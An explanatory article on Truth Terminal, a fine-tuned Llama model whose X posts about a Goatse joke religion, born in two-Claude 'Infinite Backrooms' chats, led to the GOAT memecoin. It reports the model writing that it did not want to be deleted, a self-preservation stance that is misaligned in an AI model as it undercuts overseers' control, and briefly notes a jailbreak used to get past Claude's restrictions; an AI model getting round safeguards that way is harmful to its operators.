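# Truth Terminal and the GOAT memecoin: how an AI-written joke became a billion-dollar token

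## What were Truth Terminal and the GOAT memecoin?

Truth Terminal is a language model (a program that writes text) with its own account on the social network X. Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher in New Zealand, opened the account, @truth_terminal, in June 2024. Earlier that year he had set two copies of a commercial chatbot, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, talking to each other, and one of their conversations produced a joke religion about Goatse, an obscene picture from the early web. Ayrey trained Truth Terminal on text from these experiments, and it kept posting about the joke for months. In July the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave the project $50,000 in bitcoin. On 10 October an anonymous developer turned "Goatseus Maximus", a phrase from one of Truth Terminal's posts, into a crypto token with the ticker GOAT. The account endorsed the token, traders bought it, and within weeks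 its nominal value had passed $1 billion. Blake Dodge's 2025 article on Ayrey in the newsletter Pirate Wires gives the peak as $1.3 billion.

The story spread as one about a machine that got rich. To understand what actually happened, readers need to know a little about how language models write, an old internet prank, and the memecoin market, where people put money on jokes.

### How a language model writes

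A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. During training, software compares the model's prediction for the next word with the actual next word, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that word slightly more probable. After enough training, the model can take any opening text and assign a probability to every possible next word. (Strictly, the units are fragments of words called tokens, which are unrelated to crypto tokens.) To write, the program picks a word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

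Each run of this process produces a completion. Because chance affects every word, the same opening can lead to very different completions. If just two words were about equally plausible at each step, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible texts after ten words and more than a million after twenty. No single completion is the model's true answer, and a user can try the same opening many times and keep the version they like. Ayrey worked in roughly this way. In Zarinah Agnew's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he describes selecting branches, finding "the salient parts" and generating further completions from there.

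A model straight out of this first training is called a base model, and it makes a poor helper. In Dodge's example, a base model asked for help with homework might answer "I have to get it done tonight", because that is a likely next line in a conversation. Companies therefore train the model further, under human supervision, until the most likely continuation of a question is a useful and polite answer. This produces chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Ayrey told Agnew that he sees the helpful assistant as a role the models have learned to write, and that they can write many other things. A model that has learned to continue text in general can continue a sermon or a forum quarrel about as readily as a customer-service chat, if the text it is given starts that way.

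Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on a smaller set of texts. It takes far less computing than training from scratch, and it mainly changes the model's tone, its usual subjects and the sort of character that seems to be speaking. Truth Terminal began as Llama 70B, a model that Meta lets anyone download. Ayrey estimates that the text behind its character came to perhaps 500 megabytes, about as much as several hundred novels in plain text. In response to Andreessen's offer of money, Truth Terminal posted that "I was set up to make fart jokes ...". A chat assistant that began a sentence with "I was set up to" would nearly always go on to say something about helping people.

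The model produces sentences that sound like wishes by the same process. Ayrey recalls that when he first switched it on, it wrote that it did not want to be deleted and felt sad when he turned it off. He had trained it on his own chats with Claude, many of them about consciousness and selfhood, and a model trained that way will often write such lines, whether or not anything lies behind them. Ayrey told Agnew that these systems "put on really good simulations of people" and that he saw a deep risk in users coming to believe the systems had a soul. He and most of the press have also described the model more loosely than that. When reporters write that Truth Terminal "wanted" a coin or "decided" to promote one, the observable fact is that the model produced text to that effect and the text appeared on X.

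### Goatse, memes and carriers

Goatse was a shock site, a web page meant only to disgust whoever opened it. Its front page showed a single photograph of a naked man bending over and stretching his anus open with both hands. The picture had circulated in pornographic discussion groups since about 1997, and a group of hackers who called themselves the Hick Crew began posting it in Christian chatrooms for fun. In 1999 one of them made a site for it. The address used Christmas Island's country suffix, .cx, so that "goatse.cx" sounded like "goat sex" when read aloud. The island's registry suspended the address in January 2004 after a resident complained, but copies had already spread across the web.

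People knew the site mostly through a prank. They disguised the link as something else and sent it to friends on messaging services, according to Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet culture. After the site went offline, the software developer Simon Willison (2004) recalled on his blog that he had used it at university "to scare people out of my room".

Over time, people could allude to the picture without showing it, since anyone who had seen it would recognise two hands pulling a hole open. In 2005 the New York Times ran a photograph of the blogger Anil Dash in a T-shirt with the word "Goatse" between two stylised hands. In 2007 BBC News broadcast a viewer's proposal for the London Olympics logo in which a pair of hands stretched the zero of "2012"; an editor later explained that his team had not spotted the reference. Much of the fun was knowing that many people would miss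 the joke. "Goatseus Maximus" works in the same way, since readers who don't know about Goatse see only mock Latin, perhaps the name of a Roman general. Know Your Meme's *Goatseus Maximus (GOAT)* explains the pun on gluteus maximus, the large muscle of the buttocks. Twenty years of such jokes, and of articles explaining them, also left a lot of writing about Goatse on the web. Companies train language models on web text, which is presumably how two copies of Claude could write about a picture from a site that closed two decades earlier.

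Goatse is a textbook meme. The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word in 1976, by analogy with "gene", for an idea or habit that spreads because people copy it. The captioned pictures that most people now call memes are one example, and tunes, rumours and religious doctrines are others. Copies are seldom exact, and some altered versions catch on better than the original. People turned the Goatse photograph into a two-handed gesture, then turned the gesture into a T-shirt and a logo.

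A carrier is a person who passes an idea on by repeating it or acting on it. Carriers need not believe the idea, or even like it. The student who sent the link to a friend was a carrier, and so were the BBC's editors, who didn't know what they were showing. Someone who buys a coin with a silly name only in the hope of selling it at a profit next week is also a carrier, because the purchase moves the price and the price draws more people to the name. The creator of GOAT was an unusually consequential carrier, who turned a phrase from a post into something others could buy.

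Ayrey goes further. "We don't have our memes. Our memes have us," he told Agnew, and elsewhere in the interview he credits stories with their own agency. The slogan captures some of how it feels to watch a joke get out of hand, but the definition doesn't require memes to have agency. People copy them for their own reasons, such as amusement, belonging or money, and we can ask what any particular person's reasons were. A language model can produce far more new wordings of an idea than any person could, at almost no cost, but a wording spreads only if someone repeats it.

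### Memecoins, pump.fun and market capitalisation

A blockchain is a public record of who owns what, which many computers keep jointly, and a crypto token is a unit of ownership in that record. A memecoin is a token that takes its name from a joke or meme and has no business behind it. The oldest well-known example is Dogecoin, which software engineers created in 2013 from a popular picture of a Shiba Inu dog. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Statement on Meme Coins*, from February 2025, compares memecoins to collectibles: people buy them for entertainment and social interaction, they have little or no use, and their value comes mainly from speculation. Unlike a share in a company, a memecoin carries no right to profits or assets, which is one reason the staff concluded that the typical memecoin is not a security. US securities law therefore does not protect buyers, though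 other laws against fraud still apply. The statement has no legal force and came out four months after GOAT's launch, but its description fits GOAT.

*Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens* (Marino, Naviglio and colleagues, 2026) borrows a comparison from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who likened the stock market to a newspaper beauty contest in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers pick. Each entrant tries to guess what the others will like, while the others do the same. People buying company shares can at least consider earnings, but memecoin buyers have little to go on except their guesses about other people. Anything that draws many people's attention to one coin at the same moment can therefore raise its price.

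Making such a coin used to take some programming. In January 2024, the website Pump.fun opened on Solana, a fast and cheap blockchain, and let people make one in a few minutes for a few dollars. By November 2024 its users had created more than 3 million tokens, about seven a minute, according to *The Memecoin Phenomenon* (2025). Creators need no company, plan or money to back the coin, because the site's software sells it.

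The selling follows a formula, which Marino and colleagues set out. Every coin starts with a supply of 1 billion tokens. The site offers 793.1 million of them for sale and holds back the rest. To set the price, the software behaves as though it had a pot containing 30 SOL, Solana's own currency, and 1.073 billion tokens, and it keeps the product of the two amounts constant:

SOL in the pot × tokens in the pot = 30 × 1.073 billion

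Ignoring the fee, a buyer who pays 10 SOL raises the first amount to 40. The second must then fall to about 805 million, and the buyer receives the difference, about 268 million tokens. The next person to pay 10 SOL gets only 161 million. The price rises with every purchase and falls with every sale. Once buyers have put in about 85 SOL, the price is nearly fifteen times its starting level and the coin "graduates", meaning it moves to an ordinary crypto exchange along with the buyers' SOL and the tokens the site held back.

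Of the 655,770 coins that users created in September 2025, the month that Marino and colleagues studied, only 4,338 graduated, or about one in 150. Since all of them ran on the same code, the difference lay in how many people bought them, how fast, and with how much money. The shared code protects buyers from some common frauds, such as tokens that their owners cannot sell. But Marino and colleagues found creators systematically pumping up their own coins and then selling out to later buyers, and the formula shows why buying early is an advantage. *The Memecoin Phenomenon* therefore seems too generous in crediting the site with preventing "rug pulls", in which a coin's makers run off with the money, on the ground that nobody receives tokens before the public sale.

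GOAT started from the same template a year earlier. About a week after its launch, the token had roughly 20,000 holders and a total supply of about 1 billion, according to *GOAT*, a report from the crypto news site Unchained.

A coin's size is usually measured by its market capitalisation, which is the latest price of one token multiplied by the number of tokens. A price listing from around 23 October 2024, which Know Your Meme reproduces, shows GOAT at $0.4867 with 1 billion tokens in circulation, giving it a market capitalisation of about $487 million. With that many tokens, GOAT would be worth more than $1 billion at any price above $1.

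### Two questions about the episode

Accounts disagree about how independently Truth Terminal acted. *Truth Terminal*, a podcast episode by Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), presents it as an "autonomous chatbot" that produces its posts independently. Andreessen was by then its best-known donor. In the same month *Preaching the Goatse gospel*, a timeline from the crypto news outlet Blockworks, judged the label "AI agent memecoin" only half true, because a model wrote the posts but Ayrey approved them. Ayrey had written in a July post, recorded in Know Your Meme's *Truth-terminal*, that "there's no unsupervised posting yet". So how much did people steer events, from the first conversation between the two chatbots to the last purchase of the coin?

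Ayrey called Truth Terminal "a study in memetic contagion" and said he was partly studying the risk of models generating ideas without end or supervision. Whether GOAT is evidence of that risk depends a good deal on how much people steered what happened. If the joke spread with little human selection, then a language model came up with something that thousands of strangers acted on, and other models could do it again. If people chose at each step which text to keep, post, fund and trade, the episode is mostly evidence of what people will do with an endless supply of machine-written material.

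## Where did the joke religion come from?

Anthropic released Claude 3 on 4 March 2024, and Ayrey was soon spending his evenings talking to Opus, the largest version. He would bring up sex, consciousness or disappearing into the void and then gently push the model further. He told Pirate Wires that the replies got weirder and weirder. To get his evenings back, he connected two copies of the model so they could talk without him. On 19 March he announced a website of their conversations, which became known as the Infinite Backrooms, after an internet horror story about an endless maze of empty rooms.

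### Two copies of Claude and an imaginary computer

Chat software gives a model a script with two parts, the user's and the assistant's, and the model writes the assistant's next lines. A person usually writes the user's lines, but in the Infinite Backrooms another copy of Claude wrote them. One copy, the explorer, typed commands as if at a command line, a text-only screen where programmers control a computer with short instructions such as "ls", which lists files. The software passed each command to the other copy, the simulator, which had instructions to play the computer. There was no real computer, so the simulator made up the output, including every file the explorer opened, and the software sent it back to the explorer as the user's next message. The explorer then typed another command.

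At each turn the model reads the whole exchange so far, which is its only memory of the conversation. Once a theme came up, it stayed in the text that both copies were continuing, and no user stepped in to change the subject.

People still wrote the openings. Know Your Meme's *Claude Backrooms* says the simulator's instructions came from a "world building sim" prompt that an X user, @karan4d, had posted on 15 March, and it describes the other copy as being in its default state. Ayrey says he had steeped that copy in talk of self-awareness and consciousness. An opening message from one early conversation suggests that both descriptions can be true, because it gives the ordinary model an unusual start. In it, a person greets Claude warmly, mentions that another copy found the experience "quite expansive and illuminating", and invites it to explore "the boundaries of your cognition".

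In the same message, the writer promises to guide the conversation "forward step-by-step" and to stop it with Ctrl-C, the usual way to halt a program, if things get too intense. So at least one early conversation began with a human planning to take part rather than leave the two machines alone. A few turns in, the two copies were writing about the "eschaton", the end of the world.

An open-source imitation of the site, with logs from October 2024, shows in more detail what such a starting prompt can look like. Other people wrote the code, and Ayrey's may have differed in any detail. Its command-line template repeats the greeting almost word for word but leaves out the promise of guidance. The template then supplies a reply in which the AI enthusiastically accepts the invitation. This is effective because a program that continues text will probably keep being bold if the assistant in the script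 has already agreed to be. A second message asks the explorer to stay in character and avoid "paragraphs and reflections". The simulator gets shorter and odder instructions. It is "in a CLI mood" (command-line interface), punctuation is optional, "meaning is optional", and "hyperstition is necessary". A hyperstition is a fiction that helps make itself real because people act on it.

In one of the logged runs, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o used this template. The explorer listed the files and opened "readme", which the simulator filled with "welcome to the hyperstition simulator". Later commands turned up a folder named "paradoxengine" and a poem about fractals and infinity. So a model from a different company, started in much the same way, produced a similar blend of computing and mysticism and took some of its vocabulary straight from the instructions. Though this is only one run, it is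 a good reason not to attribute everything strange in the Backrooms to Claude.

The LessWrong post *Truth Terminal: A reconstruction of events* says that Ayrey fine-tuned Claude Opus for the project. Ayrey and Know Your Meme both describe only prompting. If they are right, the model in the Backrooms was the same one Anthropic sold to its customers.

By early April the site held over 200 conversations, and Ayrey later put the total at 9,000. He told Pirate Wires that in about a third of them, the two copies converged on ideas from Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism. They wrote about evaporating into the void, or tried to "fuse" and finish each other's sentences. Ayrey gave no method for the count, so "about a third" is best read as his impression from reading many of the conversations.

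### The gospel

One conversation was about Goatse. Its best-remembered line, written in capitals between rows of leering faces made from punctuation marks, was an instruction to readers to prepare their anuses "for the great Goatse of Gnosis". Gnosis is Greek for knowledge. The Gnostics, religious groups of the first centuries AD, believed that secret knowledge could free the soul from a flawed material world. In the Goatse Gospel, the secret knowledge comes from the picture, and anyone who sees and understands it gains insight into the nature of existence.

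Pirate Wires reproduces a longer passage in verse. It describes a "great cosmic joke", in which all strife and suffering belong to "the playful dance of Totality" and the profane and the sacred are the same thing. It then says that "To gaze into goatse is to gaze into God's anus", which is in turn to gaze into one's own. The next line combines "I Am That I Am", God's answer to Moses in Exodus, with "the Alpha and the Omega" from Revelation. Apart from the references to Goatse, most of this resembles popular books on mysticism, where opposites dissolve and the self turns out to be one with everything, and the joke depends on how little has to change to include Goatse.

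Ayrey saw the appeal at once. He recalled thinking that the text was "actually quite a sticky meme" and that two AIs "yapping with each other" had made it. He compared it to the mock religions of the forum 4chan and said that it was centered on "the goatse mandala". A mandala is a circular diagram that Hindus and Buddhists use in meditation.

It is harder to say whether they made it unaided. Pirate Wires doesn't give the opening prompt of the Goatse conversation or report whether a person typed into it, and the early conversation with a human guide shows that Ayrey's set-up allowed for that. Ayrey was also interested in Goatse. In chats he later used to train Truth Terminal, he had asked Claude for Goatse memes featuring the Minions, the yellow cartoon characters, and Claude had refused. If he made those requests before the gospel appeared, Goatse was already on his mind when he was setting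 up the Backrooms, but if he made them afterwards, they show only that he liked the joke. Either way, the refusals suggest that Claude would write scripture about Goatse while role-playing as a computer but turned down a cartoon of it when a user asked.

### How much was Claude's own tendency?

Even if nobody typed "Goatse", the religious tone might have come from Ayrey's prompts. Anthropic later ran an approximate test of this for its May 2025 report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4. The company connected pairs of copies of the model, let them talk without a task, and recorded 200 conversations of 30 turns each.

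In 90 to 100 percent of the interactions, the copies quickly began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and moved into spiritual and poetic language. By the thirtieth turn, most had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often using Sanskrit, strings of emoji, or blank space to represent silence. The word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared 54 times on average. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reported that it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way. An attractor is a condition that a system tends to settle into from many starting points.

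Even when it had a specific and sometimes harmful role to perform, Opus 4 reached the same mystical state within 50 turns in about 13 percent of automated safety tests. But when Anthropic let the two copies end the conversation at any point, they stopped after about seven turns, having discussed consciousness and thanked each other, and generally did not reach that state. The Infinite Backrooms advertises unending conversation, so it will collect whatever these models write long after a natural goodbye.

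The Goatse Gospel has much in common with these transcripts. "Dance", for instance, was one of the most common words in the transcripts and appeared in 99 percent of them. Anthropic noted Buddhist and Eastern themes, which Ayrey had also found a year earlier. But the gospel is obscene and invokes God, whereas Opus 4 "almost never referenced supernatural entities".

Opus 4 is a different model from Claude 3 Opus, released more than a year later after different training. The evidence for the older model is weaker, though it suggests the same conclusion. *A Conversation on Consciousness with Anthropic's Claude* (Shanahan, 2024) contains a 43,000-word exchange between Shanahan and Claude 3 Opus on 6 and 7 March, before the Backrooms existed. It covers Buddhist notions of self and liberation, as well as hyperstition. But Shanahan opened with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's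 usual restrictions, so that it would discuss its own consciousness, and a human took part throughout. On the day the Backrooms launched, the X user @repligate pointed out that the conversations kept converging on particular themes. Anthropic's report cites posts by the same user as examples of the bliss state in other settings.

A second result from Anthropic suggests that the gospel wasn't typical output. In the interview *Claude Finds God* (Bowman and Fish, July 2025), Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research team at the company, recalls trying to get Backrooms-style text on purpose. He describes it as end-of-the-world prophecy that looks like a computer terminal and isn't especially blissful. He wrote prompts that riffed on the ones he had seen online and got "almost none of that", while the bliss state was "showing up everywhere". So the general drift towards spirituality needed hardly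 any prompting, but the Backrooms style depended on something Bowman didn't reproduce. That may have been the exact wording of the prompts, or some quality of Claude 3 Opus that its successors lacked.

### Why the conversations drift

Scott Alexander's explanation, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, is that a slight bias compounds. He compares it to a game in which people asked ChatGPT's image generator to reproduce a photograph, then to reproduce the reproduction, and so on hundreds of times. Whatever the first picture showed, the last tended to be a grotesque caricature of a black person. Alexander guesses that the generator had a faint bias towards adding diversity, too small to notice in one image, which grew with each copy. Two Claudes in conversation are in a similar loop, because each builds on the other's last message. To illustrate with an invented figure, if each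 message were 5 percent more spiritual than the one before, the messages would be more than 4 times as spiritual after 30 rounds of growth and nearly 19 times after 60.

Alexander traces the bias itself to the character that Anthropic gave Claude. He presumes that the company trained the model to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, and that the nearest match in human writing was "kind of a hippie". This character will talk about flatworms if a user asks about flatworm genetics, but nothing limits the bias when the model talks only to a copy of itself.

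Bowman thinks this explanation is about right, but his colleague Kyle Fish, who works on the possible welfare of AI systems at Anthropic, is less satisfied. He would not have guessed that spirituality, out of all Claude's leanings, would dominate nearly every time. The conversations also move from philosophy to manic joy and then to a calm near-silence, whereas Clara Collier, one of the interviewers, said a loop of mutual exaggeration should get more and more manic. Compounding does much more to explain why the conversations drift than why they take this particular route.

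The blogger nostalgebraist starts instead from the assistant character. Companies never fully specify this character, so the model fills the gap with patterns from everything else it has learned. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) connect this idea with the drift and suggest that, without a human partner, the character may settle into whatever mode training reinforced most. Being AIs is an obvious shared topic for two AIs with no task, and fiction has many examples of machines wondering about their own minds.

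Another proposal is that the trigger is self-reference, which doesn't require a second copy of the model. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers prompted models from several families, each on its own, to keep attending to their own processing. The models then produced first-person reports of experience, and their descriptions of the state resembled one another more closely than descriptions from the comparison conditions did. On this view, two copies of Claude discussing Claude are one way of producing self-reference. The invitation to explore "the boundaries of your cognition" would be another, so this explanation allows the largest role for Ayrey's prompts.

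Later experiments support the idea that long self-conversation brings out habits that differ from model to model. Ko and Geiping had pairs of identical models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, then converted each message into a list of 384 numbers, placing messages with similar content close together. The debates began in much the same region and then separated by model. For every model they scored, the distance to the nearest other model's endings was greater than the spread among its own endings. The pattern held when the researchers removed the instructions to argue for or against. Because the debates were about policy and the models differed largely in style, the study supports the general mechanism but provides little evidence about mysticism.

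Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, looked for the bliss state by running 60-message conversations between copies of seven models. An AI judge sorted each stretch into one of six phases. Four models, from four different developers, reached the last two phases, spiritual convergence and "symbolic compression", within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. Models from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba were among the four, so the way Anthropic shapes Claude's character can't fully explain the state. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that it reflects the dynamics of dialogue more than any particular model, but that is hard to reconcile with the three models that mostly did not reach it.

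One of their four models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and their finding conflicts with Anthropic's. For its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 200 conversations on each of several of its models. The blissful ending appeared in 32 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none from the 4.5 generation onwards. The findings may differ partly because of definitions. Anthropic counted long runs of capitalised affirmations, infinity signs and celebratory emoji as bliss and classed exchanges of single emoji separately, whereas a judge looking for "symbolic compression" could plausibly accept both. The opening instructions also differed.

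The drift also varies widely between models in Anthropic's series. Consciousness was the main topic in 72 percent of conversations between copies of Claude Sonnet 4, but in fewer than 5 percent of those between copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Over half of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in coherent but circular talk about being unable to end the conversation. Given this variation, the figures for Opus 4 can't be assumed to apply to Claude 3 Opus, but they do make it unsurprising that Ayrey's two copies talked like mystics.

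### Why Goatse?

No theory of the drift predicts Goatse in particular. A model with a spiritual bias could have written about the lotus or the spiral instead, as Opus 4 usually did with similar symbols. Chance may partly explain why Goatse appeared. Suppose a set-up like Ayrey's produced a Goatse religion once in every 1,000 conversations. The probability of seeing at least one in n conversations would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or 18 percent for 200 conversations, 63 percent for 1,000, and over 99.9 percent for 9,000. Someone who generates this much text should expect to find a few very odd things in it, and those are the things they are likely to show people.

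Goatse also suits a joke gospel unusually well. Goatse jokes had always divided people into those who knew and those who didn't, much as Gnosticism separates those who have secret knowledge from those who don't. A prompt that calls for irreverence and declares meaning optional makes a model more likely to combine the two. This helps explain the gospel in hindsight, though nobody would have predicted it. A simpler explanation is also possible: Ayrey or someone else may have mentioned Goatse first.

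### The first people to repeat it

The Backrooms had a small but keen following among people on X who liked pushing language models into strange behaviour. Ayrey's announcement got about 1,200 likes in its first two weeks. Followers posted screenshots of passages they enjoyed, and most people knew the site through these excerpts, since few would read thousands of rambling transcripts. Some followers ran their own versions. On 3 April one follower, @deepfates, complained about an update to Claude that may have made the conversations less esoteric. Ayrey and his friends especially liked the "Goatse of Gnosis" and made it an in-joke.

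On 20 April, a month after the launch, Ayrey published a mock academic paper, "When AIs Play God(se): The Emergent Heresies of LLMtheism", whose title combines Goatse with LLM (large language model). Blockworks gives his affiliation as the "Department of Divine Shitposting" at the "University of Unbridled Speculation". He named Claude 3 Opus as co-author as part of the joke, and it is unclear how much of the text Claude wrote and how much Ayrey chose, arranged or rewrote. Blockworks dates the religion from this paper, while Ayrey traces it to the conversation. The difference matters because by the time of the paper a human had picked one exchange out of the site's growing archive, given it a name and a theory, and presented it as a discovery about AI.

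Other people took up the framing. *Memes, Markets, and Machines*, an October 2024 paper written with the help of GPT-based tools, cites Ayrey's paper as by "Ayrey, A. R., & Opus, C.", treating Opus as Claude's surname, and lists it alongside Richard Dawkins and an article from *Nature*. *I have galloped into the infinite abyss upon a $GOAT*, by the investment research firm Delphi Digital, includes Ayrey's paper in its history of the coin and calls the Backrooms texts "sublimely prophetic". In April, though, the audience was still a few hundred enthusiasts. The paper would have its greatest effect through Truth Terminal, because Ayrey put it into that language model's training text.

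## How was Truth Terminal trained and operated?

Ayrey next wanted to train a model on his own chats with Claude, so that an AI clone of himself could continue the conversation forever, Pirate Wires reports. The article dates both the idea and the X account to July 2024, which is too late. Know Your Meme records the account's first post, "hello I am online and ready to dispense truths", on 17 June, so the model must have existed by then. Before it posted on X, the model talked with other chatbots on a Discord server, according to the LessWrong reconstruction.

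### The base model and its training text

Most accounts agree that Truth Terminal is a Llama model with about 70 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, but they disagree about the version. The LessWrong reconstruction names Llama 3.1, whereas the introduction to Agnew's interview with Ayrey says only "Llama 70b". Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 on 23 July, five weeks after Truth Terminal's first post, so the model that opened the account can't have been Llama 3.1 and was most likely Llama 3. Ayrey may have moved to the newer version later. The Daily Dot reported that a wish list Truth Terminal posted in July, during its exchange with Andreessen, included $10,000 to $15,000 for fine-tuning, so retraining was at least possible. Alternatively, people writing in the autumn may have assumed that the model was the latest version.

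Know Your Meme mistakenly describes Truth Terminal as running on Claude 3. Unlike Llama, Claude has never been available for anyone to download and fine-tune. The confusion is understandable, since Claude wrote much of the training text and Truth Terminal later joined copies of Claude in Backrooms conversations.

People had built models of this kind before. In *Replacing my best friends*, Willison describes a project whose maker extracted old messages from the database on a Mac and fine-tuned a model on them to simulate ongoing conversations.

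Ayrey's 500 megabytes is a lot of text for one person, but very little compared with Llama's original training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens, according to Sequoia Capital's *Meta’s Joe Spisak on Llama 3.1 405B*, and used about as many for Llama 3. At four characters per token, 500 megabytes is about 125 million tokens, or 1/120,000 of that amount. Ayrey told Agnew that this was "all it took to grok my ontology", meaning to absorb his worldview. Llama had already learned English, the old internet and a huge range of characters, so fine-tuning only had to make it favor one of those characters.

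Chats alone don't easily explain the figure, though. Five hundred megabytes of plain text is more than 80 million words, which would take over 5,500 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Only about 2,500 hours passed between the release of Claude 3 and Truth Terminal's first post. So if the estimate is roughly right, much of the file must have been text that Ayrey never read. That text could include automated conversations from the Backrooms and repeated copies of the same chat, which accumulate quickly when someone explores many versions of a conversation that share a beginning.

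The LessWrong reconstruction instead lists the training data as about 500 of the strangest Backrooms conversations plus Ayrey's mock paper on AI religions. Those alone would not fill 500 megabytes either, unless the average conversation was the length of a long novel. The data was most likely a mixture of private chats, Backrooms transcripts and the paper, and Ayrey was probably recalling the total only roughly when he said "maybe 500 megabytes".

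### The oversampling error

The clone didn't come out as planned. Ayrey told Pirate Wires that he "fucked up the code" that prepared the training text, so that it oversampled exchanges in which he had said something that made Claude refuse. These exchanges made up most of the training data, a larger share than they had in the original collection.

Claude answered most of what Ayrey wrote, including long talks about consciousness, but refused things like the Goatse Minions. Anyone could therefore have found his crudest messages by searching for Claude's refusals and looking one message up. The bug accidentally did something close to this. Since the clone was meant to write Ayrey's side of the conversation, it presumably learned the requests and not Claude's polite ways of declining them.

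An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose Ayrey's archive held 1,000 exchanges and Claude had refused him in 50 of them. If the software used every exchange once, refused requests would make up 5 percent of the training text. Now suppose a bug put in each of those 50 exchanges 40 times. That gives 50 × 40 = 2,000 copies of refused requests against 950 of everything else, so their share is 2,000 ÷ 2,950, or 68 percent. In general, if a share p of the examples appears k times each, it grows to

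kp ÷ (kp + 1 − p)

With p at 5 percent, anything over 19 copies gives the refused requests a majority.

Training pushes a model towards the frequencies in its training text. A model that matched them exactly would write in the style of a refused request about two times in three, compared with one time in twenty for an unspoiled clone. The difference is much greater over a whole conversation. If each message were an independent draw, the chance of ten in a row without anything provocative would be 60 percent for the unspoiled clone and about one in 80,000 for this model.

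Real fine-tuning is more complicated than this, and repetition makes the problem worse. The copies add no new examples, so the model trains on the same 50 exchanges over and over, and a model tends to reproduce a phrase it has been trained on dozens of times. Goatse was among the subjects of Ayrey's refused requests, so the bug may have taught the model the subject as well as the tone.

That would help explain how one paper could have affected the model so strongly, which Ayrey's own summary leaves unclear. IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey* quotes a post of 21 October 2024 in which he wrote that the Backrooms meme got "ensouled" into the language model when he wrote "a shitpost of a research paper". A 50-kilobyte paper would be one ten-thousandth of 500 megabytes, and a single copy of something that small would not normally make a model return to the same theme persistently. The paper would need to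 be repeated, or reinforced by many Backrooms transcripts and rude requests on the same theme.

Ayrey had hoped for a model with his curiosity and self-reflection. He got what Blake Dodge of Pirate Wires calls the "edgelord, teenage version of Andy", the boy who had grown up on internet forums in the early 2000s and trolled other players in World of Warcraft. An edgelord is someone who says shocking things for attention. The only evidence for the bug is Ayrey's own account, but it fits the result. He could have fixed the bug and retrained the model, but he thought the faulty version was really funny and gave it an X account.

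### From prompt to post

The software presents X to the model as another command line, much like the imaginary computer in the Backrooms. The LessWrong reconstruction reproduces a log that begins with short instructions. They give the format of a posting command, which takes text and an optional picture, and tell the model that this command is its best friend. The model then continues the log by writing the command with a post inside it. A separate program can read that line and pass the text on.

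Ayrey selects from the model's output before it reaches the public. In the branching method he described to Agnew, the model writes several continuations from one point, and he picks one and has the model write several more from there. This produces a tree of text, and a finished post is one path through it.

*First Cloth* (2026) shows what the tree looks like in a later tool. It displays the first text made with coloom, a program for exploring branching completions. A person typed an opening about a human and a machine sitting at a loom, and GPT-4's base model generated two different continuations. The page also lists the model's most likely next word, "working", with a log probability of −1.88, which is a probability of about 15 percent.

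The operator can control much of what the model produces by choosing among its drafts, without writing anything himself. If the model offers three continuations at each of six steps, he reads only 18 short drafts and ends up at one of 3⁶ = 729 possible endings.

Sources disagree about whether Truth Terminal's early posts needed human approval. In mid-July 2024, a month after the account opened, Ayrey said there was "no unsupervised posting yet", which contradicts the LessWrong reconstruction, in which the model posted autonomously from 17 June. IQ.wiki reported in October that Ayrey stressed Truth Terminal wrote its posts without his intervention. That can be true of the wording, but it is a generous description of the whole process, because choosing which of several drafts to continue and deciding which to publish are both interventions in any ordinary sense.

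The word "yet" suggests that Ayrey meant to loosen the arrangement, but there is little sign that he ever gave up control completely. According to the Blockworks timeline, he was still approving posts in October 2024. In 2025 he told Pirate Wires that he hoped to bring in a specialist in childhood trauma, partly because of "some of the stuff that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet". He was therefore still holding posts back about a year after the project launched. The remark doesn't show whether he read every draft or whether he or some software stopped only the worst ones.

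### How old posts kept the joke alive

Only further training changes a model's parameters, so posting did not alter Truth Terminal's. Only text carried over from one day to the next, because Ayrey's software included earlier posts and conversations in the model's input, along with some of what other people had written to it. This memory was short, since Llama 3 can take in only about 8,000 tokens (roughly 6,000 words) at once, and it contained a lot of Truth Terminal's own writing.

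As in the Backrooms, a subject that fills the earlier text is likely to come up again. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model mentions Goatse in 5 percent of its posts when none of the earlier posts in front of it do, and in 95 percent when all of them do, with a straight line in between. If s is the share of earlier posts that mention Goatse, the next post will mention it with probability 0.05 + 0.9s. The share stops moving when the two are equal:

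s = 0.05 + 0.9s, so s = 0.5

When posts are fed back to the model, a subject that would otherwise appear in one post in twenty eventually appears in one in two. The share rises further if Ayrey or the audience likes the joke, because the posts he selects for publication are among those fed back.

Ayrey evidently knew about the problem. The instructions in the posting log warn the model, in capitals, "YOU SOMETIMES GET STUCK ON ONE THREAD OF THOUGHT" and tell it to return to Twitter. Know Your Meme shows a Backrooms conversation from the summer of 2024 in which a copy of Claude scolds Truth Terminal for bringing up Goatse again. The scolding probably didn't help much, because it gave the model more text about Goatse to continue from.

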